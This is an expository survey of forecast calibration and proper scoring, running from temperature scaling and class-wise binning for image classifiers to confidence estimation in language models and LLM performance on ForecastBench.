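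Expected calibration error also ignores which class the network predicted, so overconfidence in one class can cancel underconfidence in another. Low, the forecaster whose probabilities are all 10 percentage points too low, always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. Yet its "yes" predictions are right 90% of the time and its "no" predictions only 70%.

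Expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. A network that assigns every photograph a probability of 1% for each of 100 equally common classes has an expected calibration error of zero.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues favoured temperature scaling as the remedy. A network computes a number z for each class, then converts these numbers into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Temperature scaling replaces every z with z/T, where the temperature T is a single positive number. The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on validation images, which are not used in training.

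Dividing by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this is the formula Mandel and Barnes used to make underconfident intelligence forecasts more extreme, which requires T below 1. Overconfident networks need T above 1. At T = 2, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and its contribution to V rises from 0.09 to 0.1875.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature makes every prediction less certain, as measured by entropy, the highest probability or almost any other reasonable statistic. Sharpness therefore falls, but accuracy stays the same because the class with the highest z also has the highest z/T. They also show that temperature scaling is the only recalibration linear in the z values that is guaranteed to keep the predicted class. They trace the method to a test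 for yes-or-no forecasts that the statistician David Cox published in 1958, although Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibration.

At the best temperature, the average log loss equals the average log loss that would be expected if the network's probabilities were correct. This is the logarithmic counterpart of a Brier score equal to V, and it does not guarantee calibration either. If the network makes no mistakes on the validation images, which is more likely when the sample is small, the best temperature is zero, which makes every forecast certain.

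Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with histogram binning, which sorts forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its bin. The second half of the table covers ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Version | Expected calibration error | Images misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | Original | 16.5% | 27.8% |
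| | Temperature scaling | 1.3% | 27.8% |
| | Histogram binning | 2.7% | 34.8% |
| 161 layers, ImageNet | Original | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| | Histogram binning | 4.5% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet, binning improved calibration but more than doubled the number of mistakes. The paper mentions the loss of accuracy in one sentence and gives the figures only in a supplement.

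Temperature scaling can also worsen discrimination when there are more than two classes, because it can change which images the network is most confident about. Suppose a ten-class network gives one image a probability of 0.64 for its top class and 0.04 for each of the others. It gives a second image 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and zero for the rest. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.31 and 0.55, so the order of the two images reverses. Whether such reversals help or hurt depends on the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, report that many popular calibration methods, including temperature scaling, often made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They found that these methods often only bring average confidence into line with accuracy, which lowers confidence in correct answers as well as in mistakes.

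### Binning one class at a time

In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) objected to expected calibration error for the reason Low illustrates. A patient wants to know how often people given the same diagnosis actually have the disease, not how often the model is right across all diseases.

Gupta and Ramdas proposed stricter tests, including class-wise calibration, which treats the probabilities for each class as a separate set of yes-or-no forecasts. To achieve it, they applied histogram binning to each class separately. The resulting probabilities for an image need not add up to 1. Researchers had usually normalised them, dividing each by their total, but Gupta and Ramdas did not. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the class-wise calibration error fell from 0.0022 to 0.0016 without normalisation, but rose to 0.0023 with it. They called the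 benefit of skipping normalisation one of their "most striking findings".

They had not checked what happened to accuracy or to any proper score. Resin did so in 2026, using their published predictions. The predictions came from seven networks, made up of three designs each trained in two ways and a fourth trained in one. He also tried isotonic regression (the order-preserving fit behind CORP) and a smoothed version that joins the midpoints of its steps with straight lines. The table gives averages over the seven networks on CIFAR-100. "Discrimination" means separation. The score terms are averages per class multiplied by 100, and the uncertainty term is 0.99.

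| Recalibration | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| Binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
| Binning, normalised | 0.532 | 0.036 | 0.494 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.677 | 77.0% |
| Isotonic, normalised | 0.324 | 0.034 | 0.699 | 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic, normalised | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

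Binning without normalisation removed more than 90% of the miscalibration, as Gupta and Ramdas had found, but it also removed more than 80% of the discrimination. The resulting Brier score of 0.865 is not much better than the 0.99 that a network would get by assigning every class a probability of 1% for every image. Ranking the methods by miscalibration alone would put the one with the worst Brier score first.

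On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the damage was smaller but still large. Miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.009, but discrimination also fell from 8.28 to 7.18 (out of a possible 9), and accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%.

### Why fifteen bins were too few

Gupta and Ramdas used bins that were too big for the classes in CIFAR-100. They divided 5,000 validation images into 15 equal bins of about 333 images each, but a typical class has only 50 images among the 5,000. Even if the network gives those 50 its highest probabilities for the class, the top bin also contains 283 images from other classes, so the observed frequency is 50/333, or about 0.15. After binning, the network can hardly give any image a probability above 0.15 for that class, even when the photograph is clear.

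This sets a ceiling on discrimination. In the best case one bin in 15 has a frequency of 0.15 and the rest have zero. The mean squared distance from the base rate of 0.01 is then 0.0014, or 0.14 on the table's scale. Resin's networks reached 0.128, close to that ceiling. For CIFAR-10, where a class has 500 validation images, enough to fill one bin and half of the next, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 7.33. The networks reached 7.18.

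The size of the bins also explains the loss of accuracy. Each of the 100 classes has a top bin that contains a fifteenth of all images, so an average image falls into the top bins of nearly seven classes. Its probabilities for those classes are all around 0.15, and chance variation in the validation data determines which is highest. Normalisation cannot restore the accuracy, because dividing all the probabilities by the same total does not change which is highest. It does recover some discrimination, because an image in only one top bin ends up with a much higher probability than an image in ten.

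Isotonic regression avoids the problem by using the data to determine the width of each step, so a step can consist almost entirely of 50 images of one class. It still loses a little discrimination because it gives every forecast on the same step the same value. Smoothing keeps different forecasts distinct, and Resin found that the smoothed and normalised version improved calibration without losing any discrimination, although accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

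### How a stricter definition divides the loss

How much of the damage counts as lost discrimination depends on the definition of calibration. The class-wise test checks each class's probability separately. Under a stricter test, each class must occur at its predicted rate among images that share all 100 probabilities.

An image in only one top bin shows why the two tests give different results. Its list has 0.15 for one class and almost nothing for the others. The 0.15 looks right on its own, since 15% of the images with that forecast do belong to the class, but the whole list shows that the class is much more likely than that. By the stricter test the forecast is badly miscalibrated, though the list still contains the information needed to correct it.

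Resin estimated the stricter version by normalising the isotonic fits. This raised the miscalibration of binning without normalisation from 0.003 to 0.331, and its discrimination from 0.128 to 0.457. More than half of the damage was now counted as miscalibration instead of lost discrimination. The Brier score (0.865) and accuracy (48.3%) were the same either way, so they are the safer figures to look at first.

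### The case for calibration error

Gupta and Ramdas put calibration first because it can be checked. Nobody can check whether a model has found the true probability that a photograph shows a cat or that a patient has a disease, because that probability is never observed. Binning also guarantees, for any kind of data, that the expected calibration error is at most about √(1/2k) on average if each bin contains at least k validation images. They could not prove such a guarantee for normalised probabilities, which is partly why they dropped normalisation. They also warned that a well-calibrated classifier may be inaccurate, and an appendix notes that larger bins reduce sharpness.

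However, the guarantee is weak when classes are rare. With 333 images per bin, it limits the class-wise error to 0.039, but a network that always gave every CIFAR-100 class a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.01. Smaller bins would have preserved more discrimination, since a single CIFAR-100 class could fill a bin of 50 images, but bins of that size would raise the limit to 0.1.

Their method that recalibrates only the confidence in the predicted class is easier to defend, because it never changes the prediction and so cannot lower accuracy.

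Resin replies that calibration error should be read alongside a proper score and its decomposition. That seems right even for someone who cares mostly about calibration, because a proper score would have immediately revealed the problem with the binned networks.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

If engineers can recalibrate a network's probabilities after training, they can focus on separating the classes during training. They commonly stop training when the loss on validation data is lowest. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out that this loss is the sum of the reliability term and the refinement term. The two terms usually reach their lowest values at different times, so stopping at the lowest total is usually best for neither. They recommend stopping when the refinement term is lowest and calibrating afterwards.

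To estimate the refinement term, they fit a temperature after each pass through the training data and record the remaining validation loss. They justify this with a general version of Siegert's subtraction, in which the refinement term is the lowest loss that any relabelling of the forecasts could achieve. Temperature scaling tries only one family of relabellings, so the estimate tends to be too high, but it is unlikely to overfit the validation data because it fits only one number. They use "sharpness" for what Murphy called resolution.

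They trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three image collections. Temperature scaling after ordinary stopping lowered the log loss on test images considerably, and stopping by refinement lowered it further. Stopping at the highest validation accuracy gave less consistent results. On data in tables, such as customer records, stopping by refinement helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller sets were noisier.

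A simple model shows why the refinement and reliability terms can move in opposite directions. Suppose a linear classifier must separate two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. Its "expertise" is how closely its dividing line matches the best possible one, and its "confidence" is the size of its weights. The refinement term depends only on expertise, and the reliability term is zero when confidence equals expertise. Training doesn't necessarily make them equal, but adjusting the temperature can, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number. In calculations for classifiers of this kind, choosing the training settings by refinement cut the log loss by 2% in a typical example and by up to 25% in the most favourable conditions.

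Overconfidence has become less widespread since 2017. Berta and colleagues note that newer models trained in a single pass over a very large data set are often well calibrated. Fine-tuning them with many passes over a smaller one can make them overconfident.

### Twenty-one classifiers on thirty tasks

In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) also treats discrimination and calibration separately, but for tabular data. He compares 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks in areas such as healthcare and finance, with five test sets for each task. He ranks the classifiers by AUC for discrimination and by the absolute value of Spiegelhalter's Z for calibration, then splits each ranking at the median to form four groups with animal names. The table shows some of the average ranks, where 1 is best.

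| Classifier | AUC rank | Calibration rank | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 4.4 | 7.9 | Eagle (good at both) |
| XGBoost | 9.1 | 16.7 | Bull (good AUC, poor calibration) |
| Support vector machine | 16.7 | 3.9 | Sloth (poor AUC, good calibration) |
| Base rate for every case | 20.5 | 2.1 | Sloth |
| Nearest neighbours | 18.0 | 17.0 | Mole (poor at both) |

The best-calibrated classifier was the one that always predicts the base rate, whatever the input. CatBoost and XGBoost both combine many small decision trees, but Z differed significantly from zero on 40% of the test sets for CatBoost and 97% for XGBoost.

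Manokhin advises recalibrating the Bulls but not the Eagles. He tested this with the Venn-Abers method, which is based on isotonic regression. LightGBM, the third classifier here, is another Bull that uses decision trees.

| Average change | CatBoost | XGBoost | LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of Z | −32% | −86% | −77% |
| Log loss | +2.1% | −12.6% | −6.5% |
| Brier score | +2.2% | −5.0% | −1.5% |
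| AUC | −0.6% | −0.6% | −0.7% |

CatBoost's calibration improved by the chosen measure while its proper scores got worse, as happened on a larger scale with the binned image classifiers.

Manokhin offers a proof that recalibration cannot change the AUC if it never reverses the order of two forecasts. The proof omits ties, as his own figures suggest. When two different forecasts become equal, a pair that counted as 1 or 0 in the AUC now counts as a half, so the AUC can fall or rise. For example, the CORP fit to the forecasts 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 raises their AUC from 0.75 to 0.875 on the data used for the fit, because it ties the one pair that was in the wrong order. The claim holds for recalibration that creates no ties.

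He is also wrong that Z mainly tests whether the average forecast matches the base rate. The average of Low's forecasts does not match it, and Z has no tendency to detect the mismatch.

The groups are fairly robust, since 19 of the 21 classifiers stay in the same group when resolution replaces the AUC. But a median split always puts about half of the classifiers in the "poor" groups, however small the differences, so the advice to retrain every Sloth is too sweeping. The averages also hide variation between tasks. XGBoost was a Bull on 70% of the tasks, but two of the other four classifiers grouped as Bulls were in that group on no more than 40%. LightGBM's average Brier score improved after recalibration, but its score improved on only 43% of the test sets. Anyone who recalibrates a model therefore still has to compare a proper score before and after, on data used in neither training nor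 recalibration.

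## Confidence and forecasts from language models, 2022 to 2026

An image classifier gives a probability for every class. A language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no step gives the probability that the finished answer is correct. Researchers therefore need another way to obtain a confidence, and they mostly use one of four methods.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

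The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to prompt it to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer, or to choose a label such as "fairly confident". In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published an early attempt to train a model to state its confidence.

Another method, used by Alves and Vermeersch (2026) in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, scores an answer by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score measures how likely the wording was, so a correct answer with many possible phrasings may score low. In their tests, the AUC was 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the explanation and formatting around it.

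A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many answers agree. If seven of ten answers name the same city, that city gets a confidence of 0.7. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and a wrong answer that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 1.

The fourth method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) as input. Researchers grade some of the model's answers as right or wrong and fit a logistic regression that predicts the grade from the activations. Alves and Vermeersch's probe has only 2,305 parameters. Probes require access to the activations, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't provide.

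### The model's accuracy becomes the base rate

The event being predicted is now "this answer is correct", as it is when psychologists ask people how sure they are of their own quiz answers. The base rate is therefore the share of answers the model gets right, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score depends on the model.

Two models' Brier scores can mislead in the same way as those of Yates's two diagnosticians, even when the models answer the same questions. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, although its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

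The same problem arises when one model answers different sets of questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The probe's Brier score was 0.081 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 0.076 on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 7% of the SimpleQA questions, so the uncertainty term, which is the Brier score from always stating the base rate, was 0.197 for TriviaQA and 0.061 for SimpleQA. The probe's score was less than half the uncertainty term on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA it was worse than the uncertainty term, even though it was lower than the probe's score on TriviaQA.

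The safest comparison is between different confidence methods applied to the same answers.

### Equal calibration errors, unequal resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals, which were stated confidence, agreement among ten answers, and a probe. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions, three on facts and three on mathematics. Each model answered 500 questions from each set, a fifth of them reserved for testing. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst.

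The prediction failed. The expected calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the 95% interval for the largest difference was −0.016 to 0.027. The near-tie isn't surprising, because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set.

These figures also came from different sets of questions, since some signals were missing for some answers. A check on the 842 test questions with all three signals gave a different result. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty term was 0.202.

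| Signal | Expected calibration error | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had almost twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The signals' ranking by calibration error was the exact reverse of their ranking by Brier score.

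The gap in resolution is probably larger than the table shows. Recalibration gives even an uninformative signal the right base rate for each combination of model and question set. Some combinations are easier than others, so pooling the ten adds some resolution to every signal. Without this contribution, the ratio of agreement's resolution to that of stated confidence would rise above two.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model's ten answers would disagree, not whether an answer was correct, so it understandably predicted correctness a little less well than agreement itself did. On most of the factual sets, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did about as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

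Before recalibration, the stated numbers were very sharp. When the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, each of which adds at most 0.09 to V. In another version of the prompt, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and passing scored zero, so passing made sense only if the chance of being right was below two thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of at least 90.

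The stated confidence in the table came from a third version of the prompt, which used five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The three versions produced almost unrelated rankings of the questions, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. In nine of the ten combinations, no label had a recalibrated value above 0.5. The labels carried little information once recalibration had removed their apparent certainty.

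### Probes against stated confidence

Xi and colleagues trained their probe to predict correctness. It reads the activations just after the model has finished its written reasoning and just before it gives the answer. They fitted it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 new questions from each of four sets, with ten answers to each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. (The terms don't add up exactly, because of binning.)

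| Questions | Answers correct | Confidence | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 73% | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.184 |
| | | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| NQ-open | 44% | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.416 |
| | | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.177 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.455 |
| | | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
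| SimpleQA | 7% | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.532 |
| | | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The probe had a lower reliability term and higher resolution than stated confidence on every set. Stated confidence did worst on the hardest questions, where its Brier score was more than twice the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score.

The stated confidence of a second model, Ministral-3-8B, was sharp but uninformative. The model answered 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its calibration error implies an average stated confidence of about 82%. These figures and its Brier score of 0.671 give a V of roughly 0.11, so its forecasts were slightly sharper than those of Mixed, the best of the five imaginary forecasters. However, the model's resolution rounded to 0.000.

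An isotonic fit to Qwen's stated confidence cut the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, but the Brier score fell only to 0.128, still well above the probe's 0.081. On the other three datasets, the same fit left an average calibration error of 0.274, because it was based on the model's accuracy on quiz questions and the model was right far less often elsewhere.

Xi and colleagues had more success when they replaced the confidence numbers in the model's written answers with the probe's, then trained a model from the same family on the edited text. On the three unfamiliar sets, the average calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and the AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Recalibration by relabelling alone could not have produced that rise in AUC.

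The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Its AUC on TriviaQA was 0.948 over all answers, but when Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the average AUC over the four sets was only 0.650. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers gave 77.8% correct on TriviaQA, barely more than the 77.1% from a majority vote, even though at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. The probe also missed firm misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong answer in a multiple-choice test regardless of the order of the options, the probe's confidence still averaged 0.67.

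Larger commercial models have similar trouble with stated confidence. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have stronger successors. GPT-5.4's stated confidence in its answers to 750 TriviaQA questions had a calibration error of 0.194, a Brier score of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.61. A model that gave 98% confidence for every answer and was right 79% of the time would have almost the same calibration error and Brier score. Claude did better, with a calibration error of 0.077 and an AUC of 0.70.

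Seeing its own answer improved a model's confidence estimates on some tasks but not on others. On mathematics, Claude's AUC rose from 0.50 before it attempted the problem to 0.79 afterwards. On logic puzzles, its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and its calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

### Which answers to accept without a check

A business that uses a language model might accept answers above some level of confidence and send the rest to a person. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many answers different methods could accept while keeping a target share of the accepted answers correct. They tested one model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 10,705 questions. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, in which the answer appears in a given passage, and the model answered 81% correctly.

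| Method | Expected calibration error | Resolution | AUC | Accepted at 90% correct | Accepted at 95% correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Classifier that reads only the text | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate model for yes-or-no decisions | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
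| Gemma judging its own answer in a second call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

The three methods with the lowest calibration error could accept almost no answers at the 95% target. The probe was badly calibrated but could accept 62% of them. Of the answers it left for a person to check, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

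The probe's miscalibration was also easy to repair. The probe was underconfident, partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave wrong answers extra weight in training. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], by one fitted number and adds another. The calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the lowest of any method. The same correction reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.009, but the Brier score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15, about what the base rate alone would give.

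Histograms of the scores show why no threshold worked for stated confidence. The model gave only eight different confidence values across more than 10,000 answers, and it gave the same value for nearly all of them. The calibration error was low because that value happened to be close to the model's accuracy on these questions. A model that did the same on SimpleQA would have a very high calibration error, as Qwen and Ministral did.

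Methods with the same AUC can also differ in how many answers they can accept at a strict target. Token probabilities and the text-only classifier both had an AUC of 0.80, but one could accept 15.4% of answers at the 95% target and the other 22.7%. The AUC summarizes the whole ranking, while the share accepted at a strict target depends on how many wrong answers are near the top.

On six unfamiliar question sets, Gemma answered 65% correctly. The probe could accept only 20.7% of the answers at the 95% target, and no other method could accept more than 0.4%. Those figures are optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right. Both work for the consulting company that funded the study, and their results come from a single small model. They also left out agreement among repeated answers because of the computation it requires, so the study doesn't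 show whether a probe would do better than that method.

### The cost of abstaining

A model could also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to estimate how much useful information this would lose. They generated 25,000 answers, 75% of them correct, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped, giving an AUC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so any remaining problem had to come from how weakly the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

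If the model answers everything, 25% of its answers are wrong. To bring errors down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share is about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and it drops below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95.

The 5% is a share of all the questions asked. The model still answers 0.48 × 75% = 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To reduce that figure to 5%, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers, given the distributions that Yona and colleagues used.

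Yona and colleagues report that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Xi and colleagues' probe reached 0.948 on TriviaQA, which would let a model abstain from most wrong answers while withholding few correct ones. However, the probe was trained on TriviaQA-style questions, and its AUC on SimpleQA was 0.70. The exact number of correct answers withheld also depends on the shape of the simulated scores, since methods with equal AUCs can differ at a strict target.

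Yona and colleagues want models to express doubt instead of choosing between answering and staying silent. They reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model presents with confidence, and propose that the confidence a model expresses should match how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. Users would still get the correct answers, but they would have to work out which of the doubtful ones to believe. The proposal would not help with a mistake that the model makes every time.

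### Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1

When a language model forecasts an event in the world, the outcome no longer depends on how good the model is. Forecasts of the same questions share the same uncertainty term, so their Brier scores are comparable again. The typical error also changes direction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge too much about future events, for example by giving a probability of 0.6 when 0.85 would be right.

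Alur and colleagues' system comes from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news independently and each make a forecast. A supervising model looks for disagreements, runs further searches and produces one probability. The last step pushes this probability away from 0.5 with the formula that Mandel and Barnes used on Canadian intelligence forecasts, but with an exponent a of √3 ≈ 1.73 instead of 2.2. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to the forecasts they were correcting.

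The formula always makes forecasts sharper, but it improves calibration only if they were too close to 0.5. Suppose two forecasters each use one higher and one lower forecast, and the event follows 80% of the higher forecasts and 20% of the lower ones. One forecaster says 0.7 and 0.3, which are too close to 0.5, while Moderate correctly says 0.8 and 0.2.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | V | Brier score | AUC |
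| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timid | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.170 | 0.80 |
| Timid, after the formula | 0.81 and 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Moderate, after the formula | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.174 | 0.80 |

As with the Canadian forecasts, the order stays the same, so neither the AUC nor resolution changes.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the formula lowered the Brier score of the system's averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Resolution and uncertainty did not change, so the whole improvement of 0.0064 came from a smaller reliability term. Most of the improvement was in forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, because the formula barely changes forecasts near 0.5, and those already close to 0 or 1 have little room to improve.

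The correction moved the average forecast from behind to ahead of the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which scored 0.1110 on the same questions. Alur and colleagues therefore applied the formula to the superforecasters' forecasts too, and their system stayed ahead even with the value of a that gave the superforecasters their best score. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers describe the system and the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable.

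News searches can matter much more than the final formula. In a test on 64 questions that had not yet been resolved, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The refinement term can't exceed 0.25, so miscalibration made up at least 0.11 of the score without search. Without recent news, the model evidently made confident forecasts that were wrong.

Most of the other tests used questions with known outcomes, which a search might reveal by accident. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they set the forecast to 0.5 for every question with several suspicious results, the Brier score rose by only 0.0007.

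On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. The system's forecasts evidently contained some information that the market price did not reflect.

### The standing on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and regularly adds questions about events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI explains, some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts.

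Language models have quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters outperformed every model, with a Brier score of 0.081. A later update, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gave scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best models, and projected that models would draw level in May 2027. By July 2026, the institute thought they had probably already done so, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

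Whether language models have matched superforecasters depends partly on the leaderboard. Lightning Rod, a company that develops forecasting models, reported in July that superforecasters were still first on the tournament leaderboard, with several models close behind. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the case for parity rests on a preliminary leaderboard. On the other leaderboard, superforecasters led the best model by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

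Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its *Not So Fast* raises a real problem. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the models are now answering different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, so the comparison depends on how well that adjustment works.

ForecastBench now ranks forecasters by the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 0.5 gives 50%, and perfect forecasts give 100%. The index is not a strictly proper scoring rule, although Kučinskas and colleagues say it is because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. On a single question, the index is one minus the absolute error, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating their probabilities. This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows.

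No one seems to have published a split of the ForecastBench scores into reliability and resolution. The index can't be split this way, because the terms add up to the Brier score, not its square root. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether a model scores worse than the superforecasters because its probabilities are too close to 50%, which a formula like Alur and colleagues' could correct, or because it is worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.
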